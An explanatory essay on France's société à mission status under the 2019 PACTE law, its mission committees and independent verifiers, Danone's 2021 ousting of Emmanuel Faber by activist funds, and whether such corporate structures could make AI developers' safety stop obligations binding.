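# France's société à mission, the 2021 removal of Danone's chief executive, and what purpose companies outside Delaware offer for AI stop obligations

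## What is a société à mission, and why might an AI developer want one?

A *société à mission*, or mission company, is a French company that has written social and environmental objectives into its founding document and agreed to outside checks on whether it pursues them. French law has offered the status since May 2019. A company of any ordinary commercial form can adopt it without changing its legal form, and can still make profits and pay dividends.

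Companies that develop artificial intelligence have a particular reason to look at such arrangements, because some have promised to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous, and keeping that promise could cost their investors a lot of money. The French experience bears on whether a company's founding document can protect that promise. Danone, the food group, was the first listed company to become a mission company. Nine months later, it dismissed its chairman and chief executive under pressure from activist investors, shareholders who campaign to change a company's strategy or leaders.

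### Who controls a company, and for whom

Shareholders supply a company's capital in exchange for shares. They rarely run the business themselves, but elect a board of directors, which sets the company's direction and chooses a chief executive to manage it day to day. The founding document, the articles (*statuts* in French, the charter or certificate of incorporation in American usage), defines the company's business and the powers of each body. Shareholders can amend the articles by a qualified vote, which in France means a larger majority than they need to elect or remove a director.

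Hatchuel and Segrestin (2018), management researchers at the engineering school Mines Paris, argue in *Reconnaître l'entreprise en droit* that a long-term project in a French public limited company lasts only as long as the shareholders tolerate it. Only shareholders appoint the directors, and they are free to dismiss directors whose strategy they dislike. A takeover or a change in the controlling majority can therefore end the project. Some owners, especially families, do commit themselves for decades, but Hatchuel and Segrestin found nothing in company law that could make that commitment binding.

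People have long debated whose benefit directors should use their power for, which is a separate question from who holds that power. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic case for shareholders in 1962. The French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, contrasts Friedman's view with a 1972 speech on the social responsibility of business by Antoine Riboud, then head of Danone. It also cites the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, which declared in August 2019 that shareholder value should no longer be a company's main objective.

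Many large American companies incorporate in the US state of Delaware, whose courts require the directors of an ordinary corporation to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors may consider other groups only as a means to that end. French law has no such duty. It has long referred to the company's own interest (*intérêt social*) without defining it. In *De l'entrée de la RSE dans le Code civil*, Desbarats (2019) describes two camps among legal scholars, one that equates this interest with that of shareholders and another that includes employees, suppliers and other partners. The French courts took a position between the two, that a company has an interest of its own which can diverge from what its shareholders want.

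### From a research project to a law

French attempts to reform the company began long before the present law. At a conference recorded in France Stratégie's *L'entreprise à mission* (2019), the jurist Fleur Laronze traced them back to a 1950 report in favour of making business serve the general interest, and then through a much-debated 1963 book by François Bloch-Lainé. A government committee under Pierre Sudreau returned to the subject in 1975, and employers reacted very badly to its report.

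The idea of the mission company came from Mines Paris, where Hatchuel and Segrestin argued that the law recognises only the *société*, a contract between shareholders and managers, and not the *entreprise*, the joint undertaking of everyone who works in it. They proposed letting a company put a mission in its articles. Adopting or revising the mission would require both the votes of two thirds of the shareholders and the approval of the works council or other employee representatives. A mission council, separate from the board, would judge how well management had served the mission. The mission would bind shareholders as well as directors, and people other than shareholders could enforce it if the articles allowed them to.

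In January 2018 four ministers commissioned a report on business and the general interest. They chose Nicole Notat, a former leader of the trade union CFDT, and Jean-Dominique Senard, the head of the tyre maker Michelin, to write it (Linhart, 2018, *Un rapport de plus sur l'entreprise*). Notat and Senard heard some 200 people and delivered the report that March. According to their summary on the public information site Vie publique, French directors had no legal duty to maximise returns, yet witnesses complained of a "dictatorship" of the short term. They attributed it to American and British funds among the shareholders, constant comparison with companies that do have such a duty, and bonuses tied to financial results. If that diagnosis is right, a reform that only changes what directors may lawfully consider leaves most of the pressure in place.

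Notat and Senard recommended a light rule for all companies and an optional status for those that wanted to go further. They also wanted every board to formulate a *raison d'être*, a statement of what the company is for beyond profit. The government's cautious bill of June 2018 made the raison d'être optional and, as Desbarats recounts, dropped the mission company. Deputies of the governing party put it back through Taquet, Guerini and colleagues' *Amendement n° 1675*. The Sénat then removed the separate monitoring body and the rules for checking the mission. The lower house restored them in March 2019 through *Amendement n° 1061*, proposed by Dubost (2019), one of the bill's rapporteurs.

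The final law dropped part of the Mines Paris design. It gives employees at least one seat on the committee that monitors the mission, but the shareholders decide whether to adopt, change or abandon the mission, and the works council has no say.

### The three levels of the PACTE law

The resulting statute, the PACTE law of 22 May 2019, dealt with business growth in general and devoted only a few articles to corporate purpose. Lawyers often describe these provisions as a three-stage rocket, as Dondero (2023) does in *Le droit français des sociétés depuis la loi PACTE*, because each stage demands more of a company than the one below.

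The lowest stage applies automatically to every French company. Article 1833 of the Civil Code now provides that a company is managed in its own interest, "taking into consideration the social and environmental issues of its activity", in the translation of French Business Law's *Article 1833 of the French Civil Code*. Desbarats points out that this duty concerns how managers reach a decision, so they need not act in the interest of the environment, or even avoid harming it, provided that they have considered it. Parliament weakened the rule further by providing that a breach cannot void a company's decisions.

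Even so, the think tank GenerationLibre (2018) wanted the government to abandon the change, arguing that judges alone would decide what counts as a social or environmental issue and could build up case law ruinous to business.

A company can go further by adopting a raison d'être in its articles. Article 1835 defines this as the principles the company adopts and intends to commit resources to. The board of a public limited company must then take it into account when setting the company's direction. Dondero cites a 2021 government-commissioned review of the 120 large listed companies in the SBF 120 stock index. Seventy had a raison d'être, but only 15 had put it in their articles or in a preamble to them. The other 55 had only announced one, which a company can do or reverse without a shareholder vote.

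The mission company is the top stage, open to commercial companies and, through parallel provisions, to mutual insurers and cooperatives. Article L. 210-10 of the Commercial Code, in the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted, sets these conditions:

- the articles contain a raison d'être;
- the articles also state one or more social and environmental objectives, which the company makes it its mission to pursue;
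- a mission committee, separate from the board, monitors the mission and reports to the shareholders every year;
- an independent verifier, an outside body, gives an opinion on whether the company is carrying out its objectives;
- the company declares its status to the commercial court's registry, which publishes it.

In French Business Law's English translation, a company that meets these conditions "may publicly state" that it is a mission company. The status is therefore legal permission to use a name, granted in return for commitments in the articles and checks on those commitments. Article L. 210-10 lets the company choose the content of its objectives, so an AI developer could include a precise safety rule or leave safety out entirely. According to Dondero, 731 companies had taken the status by September 2022, and 79 per cent of them had fewer than 50 employees.

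### The American alternative

An American founder with similar aims would normally choose Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC), which became available on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC names a public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The company must report its progress to stockholders at least every two years but does not need an outside check. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million in shares if that is less. Directors have strong protection, because an informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of sound judgment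 would approve it. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied that rule to MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, whose directors had accepted a rescue that raised two lenders' stake from about 25 to nearly 85 per cent. Greco and Guarnera report that the court dismissed the stockholders' suit and held that PBC directors, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, need not seek the highest price when control changes hands.

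Directors who carefully weigh the public benefit and then choose revenue are as protected from lawsuits as directors who give up revenue for the public benefit. PBC status therefore allows a board to stop a dangerous project but does not require it to.

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are PBCs. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) records. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form permits directors to balance interests without making them accountable to anyone except stockholders, so it added a trust that can choose a majority of the board. But Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that a supermajority of investors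 can dissolve the trust and remove the directors it appointed. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that this power makes the arrangement workable, since the trustees will back off from anything that investors strongly oppose. That is reassuring for investors, but nearly the opposite for anyone relying on the company to halt a profitable model. Even the milder duty to balance interests could lead some investors to discount the shares, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested.

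### What a stop obligation is

A stop obligation is a duty, written into a company's founding documents, to halt the training or release of an AI model when a stated condition is met. For example, a developer's articles could bar it from releasing any model that, in tests by a named outside laboratory, gives a novice effective help in making a dangerous pathogen. If a model failed the test, the directors would have to stop its release and could not weigh lost revenue or anything else against that duty.

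Such a clause is unlike most corporate purposes, which commit a company to doing something. *Commitment in the unknown* (Levillain and Segrestin, 2019) mentions an early example from the AI industry, the Californian company Vicarious, whose stated purpose was "to design the next generation of artificial intelligence". A board can pursue that purpose for years without ever having to turn down business.

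Developers have so far made such promises mainly in safety policies, which management can revise. Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026, though commentators disagree about how far. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says Anthropic entirely removed its commitment to pause. Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog, says Anthropic kept a duty to stop, but only where it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material. On either account, the company changed the promise when it became inconvenient.

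Moving the promise into the articles would take that decision away from management and give it to the shareholders. Levillain and Segrestin thought this offered real protection, because a purpose in the articles commits shareholders as well as directors, and in the American forms they described, changing it took a two-thirds vote of each class of shares. Delaware's PBC rules no longer require any such special vote. Whatever the threshold, the shareholders voting stand to lose money while the model is unreleased. They can amend the clause if they have the votes, or leave it in place and elect directors who will interpret it loosely.

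## Who checks a French company's mission, and how?

If directors can interpret a clause loosely, its value depends partly on who would notice. French law assigns the checking to a mission committee inside the company and an independent verifier outside it, but neither can overrule a management decision.

### The conditions for using the title

The first two conditions in article L. 210-10 require a company to state a raison d'être and objectives in its articles of association, and both can be very broad. Danone's raison d'être is "bringing health through food to as many people as possible". *Incorporating Purpose* (Segrestin, Levillain and Hatchuel, 2025) reproduces several companies' objectives, which vary a good deal. The insurer Maif undertakes to "contribute to ecological transition through its activities". Danone's objectives are longer and name some of the means, such as supporting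 regenerative agriculture and protecting the water cycle. Neither company gives a figure or a date, and the law does not require one.

Registration is the last condition, and it comes before any outside check of the company's conduct. In French Business Law's translation of article L. 210-10, the clerk publishes the status if the company's articles of association meet the conditions on the raison d'être, the objectives and the monitoring, so the clerk checks only the wording. Once the status is published, the company can call itself a mission company, although the verifier's first inspection may be a year and a half away.

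### The mission committee

The law's only rules on the committee's membership are that it must be separate from the board and include at least one employee. The law sets no minimum size or term of office, and does not require any member to be independent of management. In *Incorporating Purpose*, Segrestin and colleagues ask whether a committee made up entirely of insiders, which the law currently permits, would be acceptable.

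The trade union confederation CFDT (2021) pointed out that the law specifies how shareholders take part in monitoring the mission. However, article L. 210-10 does not specify who chooses the employee member of the mission committee.

The committee's main power is access to information. It can carry out any check it considers appropriate, and the company must give it any document it needs to monitor the mission. If a developer made a stop obligation one of its objectives, the committee should be able to see the safety test results, since without them nobody could tell whether the company had to stop. The committee would have no clear claim to those results if the articles did not mention safety.

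The committee presents its annual report to the shareholders' meeting that approves the company's accounts. The position paper *Le rapport de mission* (Utopies, 2023) notes that the law does not prescribe this report's contents, although it does for other compulsory company reports. A committee could therefore describe a breach in detail or mention it in one line among the year's achievements.

That report is the strongest measure the law gives the committee. Its members have no vote on the company's strategy and no say over who leads the company. They cannot veto a decision or suspend it while they investigate. The shareholders do not have to vote on the report, and the directors do not have to respond to it.

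The wording of the law could also make it harder for a founder to give the committee more power. Article L. 210-10 describes the committee as *chargé exclusivement de ce suivi*. French Business Law translates this as "exclusively responsible for this monitoring", which suggests that no other body may do the monitoring. But the French can also mean that the committee may do nothing except monitor, and blocking a product's release is hard to describe as monitoring.

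Article L. 210-12, which DG Trésor's *Consultation publique sur un projet de décret en Conseil d'État* reproduces, lets companies with fewer than 50 permanent employees provide in their articles of association for a single mission officer (*référent de mission*) instead of a committee. The officer can be an employee of the company as long as he or she has a real job there. Dubost and Lescure's *Amendement no 2421* (2018) had proposed a limit of 250 employees.

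Even the lower limit covers most mission companies. In those that use the exception, the managers may be able to promote or dismiss the person who checks them. The limit also depends only on the number of staff, so an AI laboratory with 40 researchers and a very capable model would qualify for the exception.

### The independent verifier

If the verifier concludes that the company is not meeting an objective, article L. 210-11 lets anyone with an interest in the matter ask a court to order the company to drop the title. A critical committee report does not have this legal consequence.

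The Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances' decree, *Décret no 2020-1 du 2 janvier 2020*, set the basic rules by adding article R. 210-21 to the Commercial Code. The rules follow the model of existing outside checks on companies' non-financial statements. Verifiers must hold accreditation from the French accreditation committee, Cofrac, or an equivalent European body, and must follow the conflict-of-interest rules for company auditors. Because the system was new, the decree made an exception for a company's first check. If no accredited body was available, the company could appoint one whose application for accreditation had been accepted for examination.

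According to French Business Law's *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code*, the company's management appoints the verifier unless its articles of association give that choice to someone else. The initial appointment can last up to six financial years, and management can renew it up to a total of 12 years.

The 2020 decree left the method of inspection largely to the verifiers. The Ministère de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Relance's *Décret no 2021-669 du 27 mai 2021* then called for a ministerial order to prescribe one. The resulting order now forms two further articles of the Commercial Code. French Business Law's *Article A210-1 of the French Commercial code* sets out the work that the verifier has to do:

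- examine all the company's relevant documents, including the mission committee's annual reports;
- ask the committee, or the mission officer, how well they think the company is carrying out its objectives, and put the same question to affected outsiders where appropriate;
- ask management what it has done and what money and other resources it has committed;
- find out whether the company has set operational targets or indicators for each objective and, if so, test a sample of the measurements behind them.

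The verifier can also inspect the company's premises. It can inspect other organisations that the mission concerns only if they agree. The draft decree that DG Trésor, the French Treasury, put out for public consultation did not include this condition. An AI developer may train its models in another company's data centre or rely on an outside laboratory to test them, and either of those organisations could refuse to let the verifier in.

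Having done this work, the verifier writes an opinion that deals with each objective separately. French Business Law's *Article A210-2 of the French Commercial code* requires it to assess the means the company used, the results it achieved, in figures where possible, and whether the means were adequate given how the business had developed. It must also take account of any outside circumstances that affected the result. For each objective it then reaches one of three conclusions:

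- the company is meeting the objective;
- the company is not meeting it;
- the verifier cannot reach a conclusion.

If a stop obligation were a separate objective, the verifier would therefore reach a separate conclusion on it, and good results on energy use or employment could not hide a failure. It is less certain how strict that conclusion would be. Under the Treasury's draft, a company failed an objective if it had not made progress in line with its business since the last check. The final order has no such rule and leaves the verifier to weigh all the elements together. A developer that released a model too early could argue that a competitor's launch was an outside circumstance, and the order does not require the verifier to accept or reject that excuse.

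A clause with a yes-or-no condition would leave less room for argument. A verifier can establish whether a company released a model that had failed a named test, but would find it much harder to judge whether an insurer has contributed enough to the ecological transition.

The company must publish the opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years. It must also attach the most recent opinion to the mission committee's annual report.

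### How long a breach could go unreported

Article R. 210-21 requires the first check within 18 months of the registry's publication of the company's status, and further checks at least every two years. The Treasury's draft would have required the first check within 12 months. Companies with fewer than 50 employees have 24 months for the first check and can then ask the verifier to wait three years before the next one. SOCOTEC (2025), which carries out such verifications, uses the same two- and three-year intervals.

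Suppose an AI developer has 200 employees and holds its annual shareholders' meeting every May. Its articles forbid it from releasing any model that fails a certain safety test. Ten days after passing its first check, it releases a model that failed the test.

| Date | Event | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The registry publishes the company's status | – |
| 30 June 2028 | The verifier completes the first check and finds that the company is meeting its objectives | – |
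| 10 July 2028 | The company releases the model | – |
| May 2029 | The mission committee presents its annual report, with the favourable 2028 opinion attached | 10 months |
| May 2030 | The committee presents its next report, still with the 2028 opinion attached | 22 months |
| 30 June 2030 | The verifier has to complete the second check by this date | Almost 24 months |
| May 2031 | The committee presents its first report with the new opinion attached | 34 months |

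The committee could report the breach after ten months, if it knew about the test result and chose to do so. Otherwise, the shareholders would twice receive an outdated favourable opinion. The verifier might take almost two years to discover the breach. The company should then put the verifier's opinion on its website, but article R. 210-21 sets no deadline, and the annual meeting at which the company must attach the opinion could be 11 months away.

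A small laboratory would face the longest delays. If it registered on the same day, its first check could come as late as 4 January 2029 and its second on 4 January 2032. A breach just after the first check could go without an outside inspection for three years, and the opinion might not reach a shareholders' meeting until May 2032, 40 months after the breach. In the meantime, one employee might be the only person monitoring the mission.

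These are the longest delays the rules allow, and news could get out sooner. A model's release is public, and journalists or staff might reveal that it had failed a test. A breach during training would be easier to hide, because outsiders may not know the training is happening.

A check every two years is reasonable for most mission companies, because their objectives, such as improving people's diets, take years to achieve. It is much too slow for a rule that a company can break in an afternoon. Article L. 210-10 leaves the details of monitoring to the company, so a founder could write a faster procedure into the articles of association, for example by requiring the committee to publish any failed test within a week.

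### Questioning decisions before managers make them

Committee members may know about a problem long before the public does. Researchers at Mines Paris have studied what they do with that knowledge. *Toward "Generative" Corporate Governance for Responsible Innovation* (Levillain, Segrestin and Lévêque, 2024) draws on seven years of participant observation in the mission committee of one medium-sized French company. The société à mission status was less than five years old when the paper was published, so the observation must have begun before the status existed. The researchers found that the committee reviewed results and also held managers to account for how seriously they had looked for gaps in their own knowledge and for alternative strategies.

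Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025), in *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission*, describe the mission committee's role as "generative control". In their account, members ask whether management's decisions fit the objectives in the articles, and encourage the company to reconsider options it had ruled out. They do not act as delegates of employees, customers or other groups. Levillain, Segrestin and colleagues, in the conference presentation *Purpose-oriented oversight* (2025), stress that committees raise their questions while managers are still working out a decision, before anyone can observe its effects. At an AI developer, members could ask before a training run whether a smaller model would meet the same need.

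The presentation lists several situations in which such questions could help even well-meaning managers. A business model may stop covering its costs, two parts of a mission may conflict, or new knowledge may change what counts as responsible conduct. AI developers often face the last of these, because they learn what their models can do only by building and testing them.

Many committees seem to have the expertise to ask good questions. According to Levillain and colleagues, about 60 per cent of members come from outside the company, meaning they are not its workers, executives or directors. More than half of the committees include at least one scientist. In *Dual Purpose Corporations and Boards Expertise*, Lévêque (2025) compared 150 committee members with 226 directors at 20 mission companies, using committee reports, company documents and LinkedIn profiles. The directors mostly had general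 skills in finance, management and risk control. Committee members were much stronger in science and sustainability, but the two groups shared enough business knowledge to discuss trade-offs between profit and purpose.

This evidence is encouraging, but almost all of it comes from the group that invented the mission company, and the most detailed observation covers a single committee. The evidence shows that members ask questions early, but not whether managers gave up profitable plans as a result, and the composition figures don't show this either.

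The committee also needs management's cooperation to question a decision early. It has a right to documents, but article L. 210-10 does not require the company to consult it before making a decision, or to warn it that one is coming. A committee that meets a few times a year could easily first learn about a model's release from the press.

Segrestin and colleagues argue in *Incorporating Purpose* that a mission often concerns goals that nobody yet knows how to reach, so the committee should judge how well management has explored the possibilities. That test makes sense for a company trying to develop healthier food, but it is poorly suited to a stop obligation, which is a prohibition. A developer that releases a dangerous model after promising not to has broken its promise, however thoroughly its managers considered the alternatives.

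### The company chooses its own checks

A mission company has a lot of control over its own examination. It writes its objectives, chooses its indicators and targets, and selects its verifier and the members of its mission committee. Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) reports that this was still the case in November 2026. The Community of Mission-Driven Companies (CEM), an association that promotes the status, had just published a study with the accounting firm KPMG and Mines Paris. The study defends the arrangement as a "marriage of freedom and high standards". It argues that Parliament wanted each company to define the effect it hoped to have, rather than force every business into one rigid scoring system.

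That choice makes sense because a common scoring system, of the kind that many American benefit corporations use, measures companies against practices that experts already recognise as good. Such a system would barely cover a danger that only a few AI developers face. A company free to write its own objectives can include a precise rule about that danger years before any standard does.

The same freedom lets a company make its verification easy to pass. The ministerial order requires the verifier to check whether indicators exist, but does not require the company to have any. If the objectives are vague and management chose the indicators, the verifier can confirm that the figures are accurate without learning much about the company's effect on the world.

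The company also largely determines how independent the committee is. *Governing the profit-with-purpose corporation* (Lévêque, Segrestin and Levillain, 2023), a study of the first mission committees, found ties between them and the boards of directors, although the law treats the two as separate bodies. Outside experts can still be useful on a committee, but the company decides whether to invite and keep them.

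A founder who wanted tougher checks could write them into the company's articles. The articles could let the committee or the shareholders appoint the verifier, reserve most of the committee's seats for outsiders, and name the laboratory that tests the models. These checks would not require a change in the law, but shareholders could later remove them by amending the articles.

Both bodies, however, can only hold a company to what its articles contain. If an AI developer's objectives left out dangerous models, the verifier could give a favourable opinion even if the company released a model it should have held back. Segrestin and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether companies should have to address certain sensitive issues specific to their line of business. They also want the public to learn to notice what a mission leaves out. French law imposes no such list of issues. For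 now, the CEM is trying to develop good practice among companies that choose to join it.

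## How did investors remove Danone's chief executive?

Danone's shareholders voted to make it a mission company on 26 June 2020, at a meeting held behind closed doors because of the pandemic. They cast 99.4 per cent of their votes for the new articles, according to *Shareholder Activism for Profit and Purpose* (Christie, 2022). Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told them that they had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman". He then reassured anyone alarmed by this that plenty of other statues remained, as the political scientist Michel Offerlé recalls in *« Homo Faber »* (2021).

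The status took effect on 3 July. Danone's *Document d’enregistrement universel* (2021), its annual filing for investors, lists the four objectives in the new articles:

- improve health, through healthier products, brands that encourage better choices and the promotion of better eating habits;
- preserve the planet and renew its resources, by supporting regenerative agriculture, protecting the water cycle and reusing more packaging;
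- build the future with its staff, by giving every employee the power to influence the company's decisions;
- promote inclusive growth, through equal opportunities at work, support for its most vulnerable partners and affordable everyday products.

Danone described these objectives as part of a model of "profitable and sustainable growth", so an investor could support all four and still demand higher profits.

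The company also presented a mission committee of ten members appointed by its board. WBCSD's *Shareholders unanimously vote for Danone to become the first listed* (2020), a business association's reprint of the announcement, lists eight outside experts, one Danone director and one employee. Rose Marcario, who had just left as head of the clothing company Patagonia, became chair. The other experts included Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and the trade union leader Sharan Burrow.

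Shareholders supported Faber less strongly than they supported the mission. In April 2019, before the pandemic, they re-elected him comfortably, with 80.2 per cent of the votes.

### Who owned Danone

Nobody held a controlling block of Danone's shares, so no family or foundation could protect Faber. He owned about 0.02 per cent of the company. His predecessor Franck Riboud, the son of Antoine Riboud, still sat on the board but owned even less.

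At the end of 2020, Danone's largest shareholder was the American fund manager MFS, with 9.3 per cent of the capital. BlackRock had 6.2 per cent and the French manager Amundi 3.4 per cent. The employees' fund held only 1.3 per cent, but had about twice that share of the votes because Danone gives double votes to registered shares that the same owner has held for two years. Institutional investors owned 78 per cent of the company. American institutions held 44 per cent of that, or roughly a third of Danone.

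The articles did contain one defence, a cap on the votes of any single shareholder. At the June 2020 meeting, it limited MFS to 6 per cent. The cap does not apply if 75 per cent of the voting shares are present or represented, but attendance at Danone's meetings had been well below that. The board justified the cap as a way to stop anyone from gaining control gradually without making an offer to all shareholders.

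Such a cap does little to stop many shareholders with moderate stakes who happen to agree. Shareholders with 63.5 per cent of the capital took part in the June 2020 meeting. At that turnout, and ignoring double votes, holders of about 32 per cent of the capital could have outvoted everyone else in an election of directors. American institutions alone owned slightly more than that.

### Bluebell's letter and the job cuts

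Bluebell Capital Partners, a tiny London fund, began the campaign. Christie reports that it opened in November 2019 and managed around €70 million, mostly from its founders and their friends and families. It bought Danone shares in 2020.

On 19 November 2020 Bluebell wrote to Michel Landel, the board's lead independent director, according to the trade site Food Dive. Danone's rules required such a director whenever one person was both chairman and chief executive, and Landel's tasks included hearing shareholders' concerns about how the board worked. Bluebell complained of a disappointing share price. It asked the board to start looking for a new chief executive and to give the chairmanship to somebody else.

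Landel had already heard related concerns that autumn, when he met about 15 investors who together held some 30 per cent of the capital. They discussed Faber's two jobs, how Danone invested its money, and how it would put its new mission status into practice. Christie adds that other investors had been privately pressing for change since 2020.

On 23 November, four days after Bluebell's letter, Danone announced a reorganisation called Local First. The plan would move the company from worldwide product divisions to six geographical zones, remove layers of management and cut up to 2,000 jobs. FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* puts the intended savings at €1 billion.

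Faber's Local First plan was probably not a response to Bluebell's criticism, although Zattoni and dos Santos (2024) present it as one in *Danone*, a teaching case for business students. The plan came four days after Bluebell's letter, which is very little time to design a new structure for a company with 100,000 employees, and Danone had begun announcing similar changes in October. Bluebell and Faber were both responding to the same bad year.

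Danone also created a strategy committee, and in December the board chose a new director, Gilles Schnepp, who had run the electrical equipment maker Legrand for more than a decade.

### The campaign becomes public

The French magazine *Challenges* revealed Bluebell's campaign on 18 January 2021. Bloomberg's *Activist Investor Bluebell Pushes for Removal of Danone CEO* (2021) reported the same day that Bluebell accused Faber of missing most of the goals he had set in 2017. Bluebell also argued that he had destroyed value by buying WhiteWave, an American maker of plant-based milk, for about $10 billion. Zattoni and dos Santos note that some investors had questioned the price from the start, because Danone paid 20 times WhiteWave's forecast earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

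On 11 February a much larger investor, the American fund manager Artisan Partners, joined in by publishing an open letter from two of its portfolio managers to Schnepp. In *Letter from Artisan Global Value Strategy and Artisan International Value Strategy*, O'Keefe and Samra (2021) praised Danone's brands and environmental record but argued that the company spent too little on developing and promoting its products. They wanted a separate chairman and no former managers on the board. They had also drawn up a plan with Jan Bennink, a former head of Danone's dairy division, and stressed that it did not involve breaking up or selling the company.

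Danone published its annual results on 19 February. Like-for-like sales, which exclude the effects of currency movements and of buying or selling businesses, had fallen by 1.5 per cent. The recurring operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after normal running costs, had dropped from 15.2 to 14 per cent.

A week later the two managers wrote to the whole board. In *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy and the Artisan International Value* (O'Keefe and Samra, 2021), they pointed out that Faber's team now wanted to cut overheads it had created and sell brands it had bought. They called these "hallmarks of management failure" and asked for a new chief executive with experience in consumer goods rather than finance.

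### How much the two funds owned

Accounts of the campaign differ on how much of Danone the funds held. Zattoni and dos Santos give Artisan and Bluebell 6 per cent between them. Artisan claimed only "more than 3.0%" on 11 February, worth about $1.6 billion. On 25 February it told Danone that it held 3.7 per cent of the capital and 3.5 per cent of the votes. The regulatory notice *Déclaration de franchissement de seuil (article L. 233-7 du code de commerce)* (2021) shows that Artisan did not reach 5 per cent until 1 November 2021, seven months after Faber had gone.

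Bluebell never disclosed its stake. It would have needed 2.3 per cent of Danone for the combined stake to reach 6 per cent. Danone was worth roughly $50 billion by Artisan's figures, so 2.3 per cent would have cost more than $1 billion, over ten times all the money Bluebell managed. If Bluebell had put all of that money into Danone without borrowing, it would have owned around 0.2 per cent.

The two funds therefore probably held about 4 per cent between them, nearly all of it Artisan's. They could not have won a shareholder vote by themselves, so they had to persuade other investors or the directors.

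### The investors' case, and the reply to it

Bluebell's main argument was a comparison of Danone with its two big European rivals since October 2014, when Faber became chief executive. Christie reports the share-price figures. The total returns, which include dividends, come from a *Le Monde* article by two Bluebell executives, which Offerlé quotes.

| Measure | Danone | Nestlé | Unilever |
|---|---|---|---|
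| Share price since October 2014 | +2.7% | +45% | +72% |
| Total return under Faber | 29% | 79% | 72% |
| Operating margin in the 2020 results | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. Unilever paid dividends throughout, so its total return should exceed its share-price gain, yet both figures are 72 per cent. Bluebell must have used different dates or methods for the two comparisons. Wynne-Jones's mid-March Reuters report, *Internal Discord At Danone Helped Ripen Case For Activist Funds, Say Sources*, puts Danone's rise at 11 per cent and Unilever's at more than 50. But Danone comes last on every measure by a wide margin.

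Zattoni and dos Santos call the accusation of poor performance controversial. They find that Danone created value for shareholders at about the same rate as its rivals until the end of 2019 and then lost about 30 per cent in a year. Danone sold a lot of bottled water through hotels and restaurants, which closed during the pandemic. It also sold baby food in China, where births were falling and parents were switching to local brands.

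The share price fits this account fairly well. Danone's shares fell 27 per cent in 2020, according to the trade magazine ESM. If they were 2.7 per cent above their October 2014 level in January 2021, they must have been about 40 per cent above it at the end of 2019. That is close to the gain Nestlé's shareholders still had a year later.

Danone's weak sales are harder to blame on the pandemic. In 2017 the company set a target of 4 to 5 per cent annual growth and a 16 per cent operating margin by 2020, FoodNavigator reports. In 2019, before the pandemic, its like-for-like sales grew by only 2.6 per cent. The volume it sold fell by 1.2 per cent, so all the growth came from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products. O'Keefe and Samra also rejected the pandemic as an excuse, because Danone's water sales had fallen further than Nestlé's and because they thought the trends went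 back six years.

Much of the gap in share prices probably opened in 2020, but investors had reason to doubt Faber's strategy before that. Neither fund blamed the mission. Bluebell told the board that it supported Danone's "dual economic and social project" but argued that Faber had struck the wrong balance between shareholder value and sustainability. Bluebell partner Nicolas Ceron later described the disagreement as operational and pointed out that Nestlé and Unilever also cared about sustainability and earned more.

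### Divisions on the board

Bluebell had chosen Danone partly because the directors were already quarrelling. Bluebell's co-founder Giuseppe Bivona told Reuters that in the summer of 2020 he had been "very interested" to see signs of discomfort on the board, which he had read about in the French press.

People close to the company told Reuters anonymously that the trouble came from Faber's changes of strategy and his sometimes rigid leadership. Several senior managers had left. One source said Cécile Cabanis, the finance director, had clashed with Faber over strategy before she resigned in October 2020. She kept her seat on the board and became a vice-chair, which the activists criticised. The directors then became further divided over Local First.

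Anonymous sources in a boardroom dispute usually favour one side, and neither Faber nor Cabanis gave Reuters their own version. But other evidence supports the sources' general account. The investment firm Phitrust later wrote, on the investor network PRI's platform, that the crisis had revealed "weaknesses and dysfunctions" in the board as well as substantive disagreements. Phitrust and four other investors put the subject on the agenda of the 2021 shareholders' meeting.

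### The compromise of 1 March

The directors tried to settle the matter on 1 March. Danone (2021) announced that Faber had himself proposed to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive. Once the company found a new chief executive, he would stay on as non-executive chairman. Until then he would keep both jobs, with the "unanimous support" of the board, and carry out Local First.

The board also made Schnepp a vice-chair alongside Cabanis. Artisan had expected Schnepp to become lead independent director, but Jean-Michel Severino, a director since 2011, took that role. Zattoni and dos Santos describe Severino as close to Faber.

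Both funds rejected the arrangement within two days. Bluebell wrote to Schnepp on 2 March to ask for Faber's removal as chairman too, the trade site Just Food reports. Artisan replied on 3 March. In Artisan Partners' *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy and the Artisan International Value* (2021), its managers argued that no first-rate candidate would accept a job that consisted of carrying out Faber's plan while Faber chaired the board. They asked for three things:

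- an independent chairman, for which they suggested Schnepp;
- a delay to Local First, or its cancellation, until a new chief executive had examined it;
- at least one more director who knew the consumer goods business.

Faber also lost support among the directors. He kept promoting Local First in public although the board had not voted on it at the 1 March meeting, and one of Reuters' sources said this irritated some directors. Press reports summarised by Offerlé suggested that Faber meant to keep much of his power as chairman and to delay the search for a chief executive by several months. His closest allies, including his mentor Franck Riboud, then abandoned him.

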